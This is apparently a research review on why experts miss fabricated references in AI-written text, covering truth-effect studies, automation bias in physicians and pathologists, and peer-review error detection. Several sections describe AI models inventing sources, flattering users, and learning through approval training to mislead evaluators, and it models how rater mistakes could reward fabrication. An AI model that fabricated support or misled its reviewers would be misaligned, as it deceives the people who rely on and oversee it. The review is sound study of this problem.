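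Anat Shechter and Karl Christoph Klauer dispute that order in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025). They point out that in one part of the earlier work, a false statement could count as "known" even if only 60% of a separate group had answered correctly. In their experiment with 198 people, the effect of repetition was 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible false ones and 0.17 for obviously false ones. A model in which people consult their knowledge first fitted these results better. But in a second experiment, hints that brought the relevant fact to mind made people much more accurate without reducing the effect of repetition. So knowledge probably weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

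Reviewers also differ from most of these participants because they read to judge. The British Psychological Society describes experiments in which people who rated a statement's accuracy at first reading were protected later, but only if they had the relevant knowledge. Rating accuracy didn't help with obscure falsehoods, such as the claim that Garfield was the twenty-first U.S. president. An invented trial is similarly obscure to most cardiologists, who know their subject but not every trial in it.

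An organisation could not easily select reviewers who resist the truth effect. Calio, Nadarevic and Musch (2025), in *Assessing the truth effect’s reliability and test–retest stability*, tested 166 people twice, about a week apart, and found that a person's first score barely predicted their second. They also cite an experiment in which knowledge tended to protect older adults but not younger ones, so senior experts might be less susceptible.

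All of these experiments measured belief in a statement. When a true claim has a fabricated reference, fluency makes the reader more likely to correctly believe the claim. It can explain why she misses the fabrication only if easy reading also makes her check less. A 2007 experiment by Adam Alter and colleagues seemed to support the idea that ease reduces checking. Forty students solved more trick mathematics problems when the font was hard to read, as if the difficulty had made them think harder. But in 2015 Andrew Meyer and colleagues pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect on how many problems people solved.

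Repetition could still help a fabricated reference more directly, because an expert may have seen the title often enough to think she knows it. This could happen when many papers copy the same reference, as they did with the nonexistent work that has 43 citations in Google Scholar.

### How training can reward an invented source

In RLHF, a model writes two answers to the same prompt and a rater picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and use them to train a second model, the *reward model*, which predicts what raters will prefer. They then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behavior. The usual reward model gives each answer a score *r* such that:

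P(rater prefers B to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(A) − r(B)))

Many of the raters' random mistakes cancel out, but when most raters make the same mistake, the reward model learns it as a preference, however many ratings the developers collect.

Suppose two answers make the same true claim, but answer A includes a statement that it has no source and answer B cites an invented one. Raters who open the source always choose A, but 70% of those who don't open it choose B because it looks better supported. If 10% of raters open the source, B wins 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of the comparisons, which gives it a score 0.53 higher than A's. B will win more than half the time unless at least 29% of raters open the source.

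Training can turn this modest majority into frequent fabrication. In the standard version of RLHF, the best possible result of training multiplies the odds of B over A by:

e^((r(B) − r(A)) / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty for change. If β is 0.25, the odds rise by a factor of 8.4, so a model that chose B over A 10% of the time before training would choose it 48% of the time afterwards.

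The effect could also depend on what raters believe. If 80% of them opened the source when they doubted the claim, B would win only 14% of those comparisons, and training would discourage it. The model could then learn to invent sources only for claims most raters believe, if it could predict which claims those were. Raters who check less when they agree would pass that bias on to the text that later reviewers read.

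These numbers are assumptions, and developers can change the incentives. An automatic penalty for references that don't exist would remove the reward for inventing them, but citing a real paper that doesn't support the claim would still be rewarded, because raters are also unlikely to notice that problem unless they read the paper.

### What sycophancy tests have found

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published the best-known early evidence in 2023. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes how they studied five AI assistants, looking for answers that matched users' views, gave in to users on factual matters or repeated users' errors. They also analyzed human ratings and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer a rater preferred.

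Training on human approval is unlikely to be the only cause of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in a model before reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began, and only some forms of it increased during RLHF. A year earlier, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to repeat the user's preferred answer, and that models without RLHF did so about as often as models with it. Internet text contains many conversations between people who already agree, so a model can learn the pattern by imitation.

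A clearer example of user approval shaping a model came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Later tests measure different behaviors. One is regressive sycophancy, the term *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses when a model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one after the user objects. *SycEval* (2025), by Aaron Fanous and colleagues, found this in 14.7% of cases across three models that answered mathematical and medical questions, with the highest rate when the objection cited a source. *ELEPHANT*, a benchmark by Myra Cheng and colleagues, tested 11 models on personal conflicts and found that they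 sided with whichever party was asking in 48% of cases. A *Nature* paper of April 2026, cited in *Pander Score* (2026), reports that training models to sound warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy.

The models tested in *SycEval* and *ELEPHANT* are at least a year older than those in use in late 2026, so the rates may be out of date. None of these tests counts invented references. They show that models tend to adjust their conclusions to the user, which supports only part of this view.

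In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to that of a model writing for a reviewer. They first identified the positions that four models took consistently on 145 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas. They then asked each model to choose a side to defend before a judge, whom they described as likely to hold the view opposite to the model's. The models often switched to the judge's side, but they rarely switched when the judge was not described.

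The models were nevertheless more persuasive when they argued for their original positions. But another AI model, which compared the arguments without being told their source, preferred those against the writing model's original position. It rated them clearer and more relevant, and they tended to cite more evidence and examples. A model that adopts a reviewer's view might therefore produce a better-looking case for it. However, the researchers told the models to persuade, used AI judges throughout and did not check whether the evidence was real.

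Jiaxin Wen and colleagues' *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides the most direct evidence about human reviewers. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. Training the models on human approval did not make them better at the tasks, but evaluators accepted their wrong answers 24.1 percentage points more often on questions about long passages and 18.3 points more often on programming tasks.

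The evaluators are unlikely to have had strong prior beliefs about the questions, so agreement probably doesn't explain the increase. The text must have changed in a way that made errors harder to catch. But the models were small, the evaluators had little time, and nobody asked them to check references in a field they knew. An expert with an afternoon and access to the sources might catch many more errors.

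### When the expert asks for support

An expert's own question can also produce one-sided support. In 2025, Eugina Leung and Oleg Urminsky reported 21 studies of this, using search engines and AI chatbots. People's beliefs influenced their search terms, so someone worried about caffeine might look up its risks instead of its effects. The narrow results then changed their minds less than broader ones would have.

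A model can fabricate support for a claim that can't be supported. In *BrokenMath* (2025), Ivo Petrov and colleagues altered theorems from mathematics competitions to make them false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5, the best of the models they tested, produced a supposed proof 29% of the time. The fabricated support in those cases was the reasoning itself rather than an invented source.

The same problem arises with references when a writer asks a model for a paper to support a sentence she has already written. If she had started with the paper, she could have adjusted the sentence to fit its findings, but now only the reference can change. A suitable paper often exists, but her claim may be slightly stronger than any published result, or so widely accepted that nobody has tested it recently. The right answer is then that no good source exists, but a model that tends to comply with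 requests may supply a reference anyway. Hancock's stray "[cite]" may have been a request of this kind.

Experts mostly ask the model to support claims they believe. The claims they doubt are more likely to come from the model's own survey of the literature, where a source may have prompted the claim. Fabrication could therefore be more common among the claims they believe, whereas the earlier example of 100 claims assumed equal rates. The table keeps that example's ten fabrications and its reviewer, who opens 10% of the sources for the 80 claims she believes and 80% for the 20 she doubts. It changes only how the fabrications are divided between the two groups.

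| Fabrications under claims she believes | Fabrications under claims she doubts | Caught when doubt guides her | Caught by random checks, equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 (12%) | 0.4 (2%) | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 8 (10%) | 2 (10%) | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 6.4 (8%) | 3.6 (18%) | 3.5 | 2.4 |

In the first row, the reviewer would do better choosing sources at random. That row fits a draft whose author asked for references to support finished sentences, if the reviewer shares the author's views. The last row fits a text in which false claims tend to have bad references, so doubt is a useful guide. The rates are invented, but a reviewer who knows how a text was produced can reasonably guess which row applies.

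### Fabrication without any pressure to please

Models also invent references when there is no opinion to flatter, as the tool that polished Topaz's grammar did. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues explain how such errors can arise before any training on approval. A model can't infer an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, from a general pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in a model's training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong when it answers. The details of a little-cited paper are similarly arbitrary.

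Kalai and colleagues blame fabrication partly on evaluation. Most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model scores better if it guesses. This rewards confident invention regardless of anyone's opinions, so it would affect claims that the reviewer doubts as much as those she believes.

People cited nonexistent work long before chatbots. The publisher Elsevier used a made-up article, "The art of writing a scientific article", as a sample reference in its template for authors. Anne-Wil Harzing, a professor of management, reported in 2017 that nearly 400 papers had cited it, most of them apparently because their authors forgot to delete the sample. Reviewers missed the reference even though nobody had designed it to persuade them.

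A model that has only learned to imitate scientific writing can already make a fabricated reference look right, so fabricated support can appear and go unnoticed without RLHF or sycophancy. Approval training could make the problem worse, as it did for Wen's evaluators.

### How to separate ease from agreement

Fluency and agreement are hard to tell apart because agreement makes text feel easier to read. Across five experiments in *Truth feels easy* (Nahon, Teige-Mocigemba and colleagues, 2021), 712 participants rated true statements and calculations as easier to read or hear than false ones. For written statements, the difference disappeared when participants did not know whether the statement was true, so it depended on belief rather than wording. In another experiment, familiarity with the statements did not fully explain the effect.

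A cardiologist who says a passage read smoothly and then doesn't check its sources may have trusted it because it was easy to read, or found it easy to read because she agreed with it. Ratings of how well a text reads can't show which explanation is right.

An experiment would have to vary experts' belief in a claim and the clarity of its prose separately. Researchers could record experts' beliefs some weeks in advance, then give them claims they believe, claims they doubt and claims on which they have no view. Half the claims in each group would appear in clear prose and half in awkward prose with the same meaning. The experts could also read paraphrases of some claims beforehand, to make the content familiar without giving them other reasons to believe it. Fabricated and sound references would be equally common in every group, and the researchers would record which sources the experts opened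 and which references they flagged.

If fluency is why experts leave sources unchecked, they should open more sources for claims they believe when the writing is awkward, and fewer for claims they doubt when they have recently read a paraphrase. If agreement is the reason, awkward writing and recent exposure should matter little, and belief should predict which sources experts don't open. A further comparison could present the same claims and references in text from a model before and after approval training. Any difference in what experts caught would then come from the writing, since the evidence would be identical.

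## Do experts accept AI errors because they agree or because they defer?

If experts check AI text less carefully when they agree with it, errors that match their own judgment should go unnoticed more often than errors that contradict it. If experts defer to the AI, they should accept its errors even when they had already reached a different, correct answer. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to know what the experts thought before they saw the AI's output. Several experiments with professionals come close to this test, but they involve wrong estimates, diagnoses and recommendations rather than invented sources.

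### Pathologists who had already made an estimate

Pathologists often estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because some genetic tests are unreliable when the share is too low. Counting takes too long, so they judge by eye, and their estimates vary widely. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2025) had 28 experts, 25 of them pathologists, make such estimates for 20 images. More than half of the experts had over 15 years of experience. Two weeks later, they estimated the same images again with a real AI system's estimate beside each one. The system did well on about half of the images and badly on many of the others.

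The researchers were looking for *false confirmation*, in which an AI output repeats an expert's own mistake and so seems to verify it. They took the term from a study by Rosenbacke, in which physicians judged the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of the physicians changed a wrong diagnosis after the AI confirmed it, and such cases made up two thirds of the study's errors.

Rosbach and colleagues first looked at cases in which the expert's initial estimate, the AI's estimate and the expert's final estimate all erred in the same direction. The further the AI's estimate was from the expert's initial one, the further the expert's final estimate was from the AI's. The slope was 0.61, so 10 more points of disagreement at the start went with about 6 more at the end. This doesn't by itself show that experts prefer advice close to their own view, because an expert who always moved 39%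 of the way towards the AI's estimate would produce the same slope.

The researchers recognised this problem and made a second comparison. Among cases in which the expert's first and final estimates were both more than five points off, they separated those in which the AI had roughly agreed with her from those in which it had not. They then used a regression to estimate how much her first estimate and the AI's each contributed to her final one. They also calculated her reliance on the AI, which runs from 0 if she ignored it to 1 if she adopted its estimate:

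reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

| | AI within 15 points of her first estimate | AI further away |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 78 | 139 |
| Weight of her first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight of the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average reliance on the AI | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The experts gave the AI more weight when it roughly agreed with them, and they felt more confident in the result. But advice given less weight can still change an estimate more if it is further from the expert's own. For example, if each pair of weights is scaled to add up to one, an expert whose first estimate was 40% would end at about 47% if the AI's estimate was 50%, and at about 54% if it was 70%. The second change is twice as large, even though she gave the AI less weight.

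How the researchers selected cases may also have exaggerated the difference in weights. For the first column but not the second, they kept only cases in which the AI was wrong and all three estimates erred in the same direction, which could have removed some cases where the expert moved away from the AI. It is also hard to separate the effects of two similar numbers on a third with a regression. The difference in average reliance, 0.55 against 0.49, is much smaller than the difference in weights, and the researchers reported no significance test for it.

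### The same experts under time pressure

For half of the images, the experts had a ten-second countdown, and the picture blurred when three quarters of the time was gone. Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to strengthen the effect of agreement, but the slope measuring that effect fell from 0.65 without the countdown to 0.56 with it. Average reliance on the AI rose significantly in the statistical sense, from 0.49 to 0.55. The researchers suggest that deference may outweigh agreement when experts are short of time.

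The fall in the slope adds little evidence beyond the rise in reliance, though. If an expert moves the same fraction of the way towards the AI each time, the slope is one minus that fraction, so anything that makes her rely on the AI more will also flatten the slope. It is safer to conclude that hurried experts relied more on the AI in general. Lay people may do the same. *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants with 25 seconds to decide rejected wrong AI predictions more often than those with 10.

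The experiment also measured deference more directly. One kind of DNA sequencing requires a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues counted how often experts switched from their own earlier side of that threshold to the AI's. This happened in 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI. The expert corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in the other 38. The switches therefore introduced more errors than they corrected, even though the AI brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average.

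Pathologists made 38 harmful switches in 560 estimates, a rate of 7%. The countdown did not change the rate, as 19 switches happened with it and 19 without it. The researchers concluded that pathologists were largely unwilling to accept advice that contradicted them. But the 560 estimates include those where the expert and the AI were on the same side of the threshold, so she had nothing to switch to. A harmful switch is possible only when the expert is right and the AI is wrong, so the rate in those cases must be higher than 7%.

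Some of the switches may also have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert might put a borderline sample at 23% one week and 27% two weeks later. No group repeated the task without AI, so we can't tell how many switches would have happened anyway.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a later analysis by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, found that across all the images, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. This fits the view that expertise offers some protection, at least for people who have formed their own judgment.

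### Psychologists and police officers

Mental health professionals also seem to prefer an AI that agrees with them. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, showed professionals and psychology students descriptions of patients and a mock AI system's recommendations for assessment and triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care). Participants were more inclined to trust and accept recommendations that matched their initial diagnoses. Those who claimed more expertise were more skeptical when the AI disagreed with them. The study measured how likely participants said they were to accept a recommendation, not how many errors they would let through.

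In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three short scenarios each, for 294 responses in total. In one scenario, robbers had fled from a cash machine, and the officer had to choose between two places to intercept them. Interviews had shown that police expect such robbers to escape by highway, so only the place near the highway matched their professional intuition. A mock AI system recommended one of the two places at random, with or without a one-sentence reason. The table shows how much officers trusted the recommendation, on a scale from 1 to 7.

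| Recommendation | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Matches police intuition | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Contradicts police intuition | 4.73 | 4.98 |

In the statistical model, officers trusted advice that matched their own judgment 0.38 points more than advice that contradicted it (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). Each additional point of trust raised the odds that they followed the advice by about 28%, so the extra trust that came with agreement would raise those odds by only about 10%. Average trust was well above the scale's midpoint of 4 even for contradictory advice, although Selten and colleagues write that officers trusted only advice that confirmed what they already thought.

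The AI's reasons matter to a reviewer because they are a simple form of support. It explained that robbers often flee toward the place near the highway, and that going to the other place would stop the robbers from reaching the next town. Officers who agreed with the advice trusted it equally with or without a reason. Those who disagreed seemed to trust it slightly more with one, as if only they had paid attention to it. However, neither the overall effect of giving reasons nor the difference between the two groups was statistically significant.

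The researchers also varied only whether the AI gave a reason, not how good the reason was. Neither place was the right answer, so the officers' choices can't show whether they accepted errors. Rosbach and colleagues describe a study by Wysocki and colleagues in which participants decided whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. Participants used the AI's explanations to justify what they had already decided, but kept their view when the explanations contradicted it.

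### Mistakes that expert and machine share

An expert who has reached a wrong answer has little reason to change it when an AI gives the same one. The model of advice-taking in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) assumes that people never change their minds when the AI agrees with them. It also assumes that when the AI disagrees, they follow correct advice at one rate and incorrect advice at another.

In a hypothetical example, an expert answers 100 yes-or-no questions with help from an AI. She and the AI are each right 80% of the time, their mistakes are unrelated, and when the AI wrongly contradicts her, she follows it 20% of the time. The AI makes 20 errors. On average, she has already made the same mistake in 4 of these cases and keeps her answer each time. In the other 16, she starts with the right answer but switches to the AI's wrong one 3.2 times.

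She accepts all four errors she agrees with and a fifth of those she disagrees with. The agreement view predicts this pattern, but she may still have examined every question with the same care, since she was already wrong about those four before she saw the AI's answer. To show that agreement made her less careful, researchers would need to know how many of her mistakes she would have caught on a second look without the AI. The same caution applies to Rosenbacke's finding that shared mistakes made up two thirds of all errors.

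Agreement can still do harm by making an expert too confident. If she and the AI are each right 80% of the time and err independently, an answer they share has a 94% chance of being right. If they always make the same mistakes, the chance is only 80%. Experts may not account for this difference. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a study in which Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and overlooked how far those predictions overlapped with their own information. A language model trained on the literature the expert has read also shares much of her evidence. If she counts its agreement as an independent opinion, she may decide that a claim needs no further checking.

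These studies therefore show a preference for agreeable advice more clearly than they show reduced scrutiny. A reviewer's situation is different because she could find the fabricated reference even if she is right about the claim.

### Physicians who received wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a randomized trial that showed how much wrong advice can hurt the performance of people who have learned about its risks. The 44 physicians, who took part in Pakistan between June and August 2025, had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary medical resources.

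Half of the physicians got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored its possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Unchanged advice | Errors planted in three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
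| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gap in the reasoning score was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages include the three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If the second group did as well as the first on those, its physicians must still have chosen the correct diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice, a fall of 29 points. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Some of the physicians who chose correctly may not have read the flawed advice, in which case it lowered accuracy among those who did by more than the average suggests.

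The trial compared the groups' final answers, so it can't show how many physicians first reached the right diagnosis and then abandoned it. Some may have had no firm opinion. Others may have already suspected the wrong diagnosis given in the altered text and taken the match as confirmation. In the dermatology study, wrong advice barely changed physicians' accuracy, but their accuracy was much lower to begin with, so it had less room to fall.

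The study also had no group that worked without AI. The 29-point gap on flawed cases therefore combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of the right advice that the other group received. If physicians working alone would have chosen the correct diagnosis 75% of the time, then about 15 of the 29 points would come from not having the right advice and about 13 from being given wrong advice.

### Whether automation is to blame

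Qazi and colleagues attribute the gap to automation bias, an interpretation they chose in advance. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), states that a larger difference in scores would indicate a stronger bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the result may instead reflect the known harm of wrong information from any source. For example, a physician may also be drawn towards a mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter written without AI.

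The reply identifies a real gap in the design. To show that physicians deferred to the AI because it was an AI, the researchers would have needed to compare them with another group that read the same flawed text under a colleague's name. *What's the Difference?* cites an experiment in which people who heeded advice used it much the same way whether they thought it came from an AI or from their peers. If physicians are similar, Zwaan and colleagues are probably right about much of the effect.

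Whatever the reason, physicians given flawed advice did worse despite their training. But the cause affects which remedies make sense. A warning about AI would help most if people trusted machines more than other sources. If any confident wrong statement can mislead people, reviewers need a way to check the statement, whoever wrote it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a second trial by Qazi's team, tests one possible remedy.

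Fluent writing might also make AI advice more persuasive than an equally wrong note from a busy colleague. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern but found no study that tested it directly.

### An AI label that the results contradicted

Physicians can also hold on to an AI's wrong classification even as evidence against it builds up. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

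The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug did nothing. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each group. The researchers took the correct answer to be the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

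| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Experiment 2: patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians' choices limited the evidence they saw. In the first experiment, they treated about 27 of the 30 supposedly sensitive patients, leaving only about three for comparison. In both experiments, they rated the drug at nearly 70 for this group, close to the share of treated patients who recovered. They may have paid little attention to what happened without the drug.

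But scarce evidence can't fully explain the second experiment. On average, physicians treated 11 of the patients with the less sensitive label and left 19 untreated. About 8 of the 11 treated patients and 13 of the 19 untreated patients would have recovered, almost the same rate. Yet the physicians gave the drug an average rating of 47 for these patients.

Vinas and colleagues suggest that automation bias, confirmation bias and an illusion of causality may all have contributed. The physicians had no opinion about the invented disease, so their belief about who would benefit must have come from the label. They then gave the drug mostly to patients they expected it to help, so they collected little evidence that could prove them wrong. They may have formed the belief by deferring to the label, then kept it because of confirmation bias.

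The AI's role here is uncertain, as in the Qazi trial, because no group worked without labels or with labels from a human expert. People often come to believe in useless treatments when most patients recover anyway, so the physicians might have overrated the drug even without the AI. In the first experiment, neither physicians' general attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought this AI was significantly affected how they used the drug. An earlier study by the same team found the same pattern in lay people who were not explicitly told that the classification came from an AI.

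The task also differed from clinical work in that it included no patient histories, and it gave the physicians no reason to suspect the labels. Doctors normally follow tested classification systems, and Vinas and colleagues point out that the physicians probably assumed this one had passed such tests. The physicians might have weighed the recoveries more carefully if the instructions had called the system experimental.

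### What the two sets of studies show together

Both agreement and deference seem to affect whether experts accept AI errors. The pathologists gave more weight to the AI when its estimate was close to their own, but they sometimes abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one. Of these experiments, only this one reports both effects in the same people, and its two analyses define an error too differently for their counts to show which effect was larger.

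How much an expert knows beforehand may explain part of the difference between the studies. The psychologists and police officers could compare the AI's advice with their own professional judgments, and they tended to prefer advice that matched. The physicians in the drug experiments had no such judgments and followed the label. Qazi's physicians probably fell in between, depending on the case.

A reviewer of AI text can agree with a claim while deferring to the AI on the source. For example, a cardiologist may know that a drug works but have never heard of the trial cited for it. Agreement and deference could both lead her not to check the source.

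This is an inference, because none of these experiments planted fabricated support under a correct conclusion. The pathologists and the physicians in Qazi's study received wrong answers, the police received recommendations on questions with no right answer, and the drug experiments used false labels. An expert could do well in all of them without checking a source.

### An experiment that would separate agreement from deference

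A two-by-two experiment would fill this gap. Specialists would review AI-written claims that they either agree or disagree with, each supported by either a sound or a fabricated reference. All the claims would be true, so the fabricated references would be the only errors.

The researchers would need true claims that many specialists doubt, such as recent, well-established results that contradict older teaching. They could survey a field some weeks in advance and pick claims that about half of the respondents accept. Believers and doubters would then review the same sentences, so any difference between the groups couldn't be explained by fabrications being harder to spot under believed claims. Each claim would have two versions, one citing a real supporting paper and one citing a fabricated reference, and each reviewer would see only one version.

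Reviewers should get ordinary instructions to check the text before publication, with no hint that some references are fabricated. They should judge separately whether each claim is true and whether its source supports it. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejected a claim because she disbelieved it would appear to have noticed the fabricated reference.

To test for deference as well as agreement, some reviewers should read the same text under a human colleague's name. This would also answer the objection by Zwaan and colleagues. The table shows the results to expect if agreement alone or deference alone is responsible.

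| Explanation | Fabrications missed under claims she believes | Fabrications missed under claims she doubts | Effect of a colleague's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement lowers scrutiny | Many | Few | None |
| She defers to the AI | Many | Many | She misses fewer |
| She rarely checks anyone's references | Many | Many | None |
| Expertise protects her | Few | Few | None |

Such an experiment need not be very large. If reviewers miss 60% of fabrications under claims they believe and 40% under claims they doubt, a standard calculation gives about 95 fabricated references per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take about 48 reviewers if each read 40 claims, four of them with fabricated references, two from each group. The number needed could be somewhat different because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Adding the human colleague's name would require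 at least twice as many reviewers.

The researchers should also record which sources each reviewer opens. If reviewers open fewer sources for claims they believe, agreement stops them from looking. If they open just as many but flag fewer of the bad ones, agreement makes them more lenient or less able to see the problem. The researchers could check this with another group that doesn't have to decide whether to look, because each claim appears beside the relevant passage of its source or a note that no such source exists.

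The sound references are needed to tell whether agreement makes reviewers more lenient or less able to detect fabrication. If reviewers flag fewer references of both kinds when they believe the claim, agreement may only have raised their criterion, meaning how suspicious they must be before they flag a reference. If they flag fewer fabricated references but just as many sound ones, agreement has lowered their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell the two kinds apart.

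## Would experts find the fabrication if told to look for it?

An expert may miss a fabricated reference because she never looks at it, or because she looks and doesn't see what is wrong. A reminder or a checklist can help only with the first problem. To solve the second, she would need more knowledge, more time or better access to the source. One way to find out which is more common is to count how many more fabrications experts find when they are told to look for them.

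### Errors planted for peer reviewers

Peer reviewers already have the job of finding faults, yet they miss most of the errors that researchers plant. In 1998, Fiona Godlee of the *BMJ* and her colleagues took a paper the journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two, and 16% found none. Most of the reviewers knew they were in a study, but one group received the paper as an ordinary submission. The groups did not differ significantly, so knowing about the study doesn't seem to have made reviewers search much harder.

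In the same year, William Baxt and colleagues sent the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal a fictitious trial of a migraine treatment. It contained ten major errors, and the 203 reviewers who replied missed about two thirds of them. About two thirds of the reviewers also failed to notice that the results did not support the paper's conclusions. They could have seen this from the paper alone.

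Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed a larger experiment in which 607 *BMJ* reviewers were given test papers with nine major errors each. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper. They most often caught biased randomization, a way of assigning patients to treatments that could favor one group. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection pointed it out, compared with less than 40% of the others. Finding a serious error is a good reason to reject a paper, but reviewers who already dislike a paper may also search harder for errors, as Emerson's reviewers seem to have done when the trial found no difference.

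These counts may understate reviewers' ability. A reviewer who has found enough faults to reject a paper has little reason to list the others, so she may notice some that she never writes down.

### A day of training

The *BMJ* experiment also tested whether training helps. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned the reviewers to a full-day workshop, a self-taught package or no training. The training covered what editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomized trial. Reviewers got the second test paper two to three months later, and the third about six months after that.

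| | No training | Workshop | Self-taught package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found in the second paper, out of nine | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Major errors found in the third paper, out of nine | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |
| Recommended rejecting the second paper | 76% | 84% | 92% |

Trained reviewers found up to one more error in the second paper than untrained reviewers did, without spending more time on it, but they still missed about two thirds of the errors. By the third paper, the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) reports that trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained ones 2.7. Those figures suggest that a small benefit may have lasted, but they aren't separate confirmation, because they come from a single trial whose size and results match those for the third paper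 in the *BMJ* experiment.

Training had a more lasting effect on what reviewers recommended. On the third paper, 91% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, compared with 74% of untrained reviewers. Rejection was the right answer for every test paper, so the training may have improved reviewers' judgment or simply made them harsher. The experiment included no sound paper, so we can't tell how many good papers the trained reviewers would have rejected.

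### Readers who were looking for contradictions

The *BMJ* reviewers had to judge whole papers. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) gave readers a narrower task in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*. They asked 260 people, from medical students to professors, to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures of one published heart-failure study. A discrepancy meant two statements or results that can't both be true, and the study contained at least 39.

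Some of the discrepancies were simple arithmetic errors. One measurement fell from 1,546 to 1,539, but the table gave the change as −29.3 instead of −7. Other discrepancies involved patients who were recorded as taking tests after they had died or dropped out. The readers missed 95.3% of the discrepancies, and 62% of readers found none. Even the most commonly noticed discrepancy was missed by 82% of readers. Nobody noticed that the figures implied a patient had scored −24.8 on a scale that has no negative values.

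Half of the readers were medical students, but experience helped only a little. Readers who had published research and spent at least the median time of 20 minutes on the task found only 11.5% of the discrepancies.

Telling people to look may still be useful, because many of these readers didn't do it. When Cole and colleagues asked them afterwards how they had read the paper, only 30% described searching both of the main tables for discrepancies. Many had compared the two groups of patients or thought about what the results meant, as they usually would when reading a paper. A doctor reading this way may not think to subtract 1,546 from 1,539, though she could easily do it.

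The study had no group that read the paper without the instruction, so it can't show how much the instruction helped. It does suggest that "look for errors" is too vague. A reviewer of AI text might respond by reading more carefully, but she wouldn't learn that way whether a cited trial exists.

### Scientists who checked answers about their own papers

A more specific prompt worked better in an experiment with AI text. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, recruited ten scientists and engineers through NASA's Langley Research Center, each with 10 to 45 years of research experience. Each expert chose three of their own papers and asked 12 questions about them. An AI system retrieved passages from the papers and wrote the answers.

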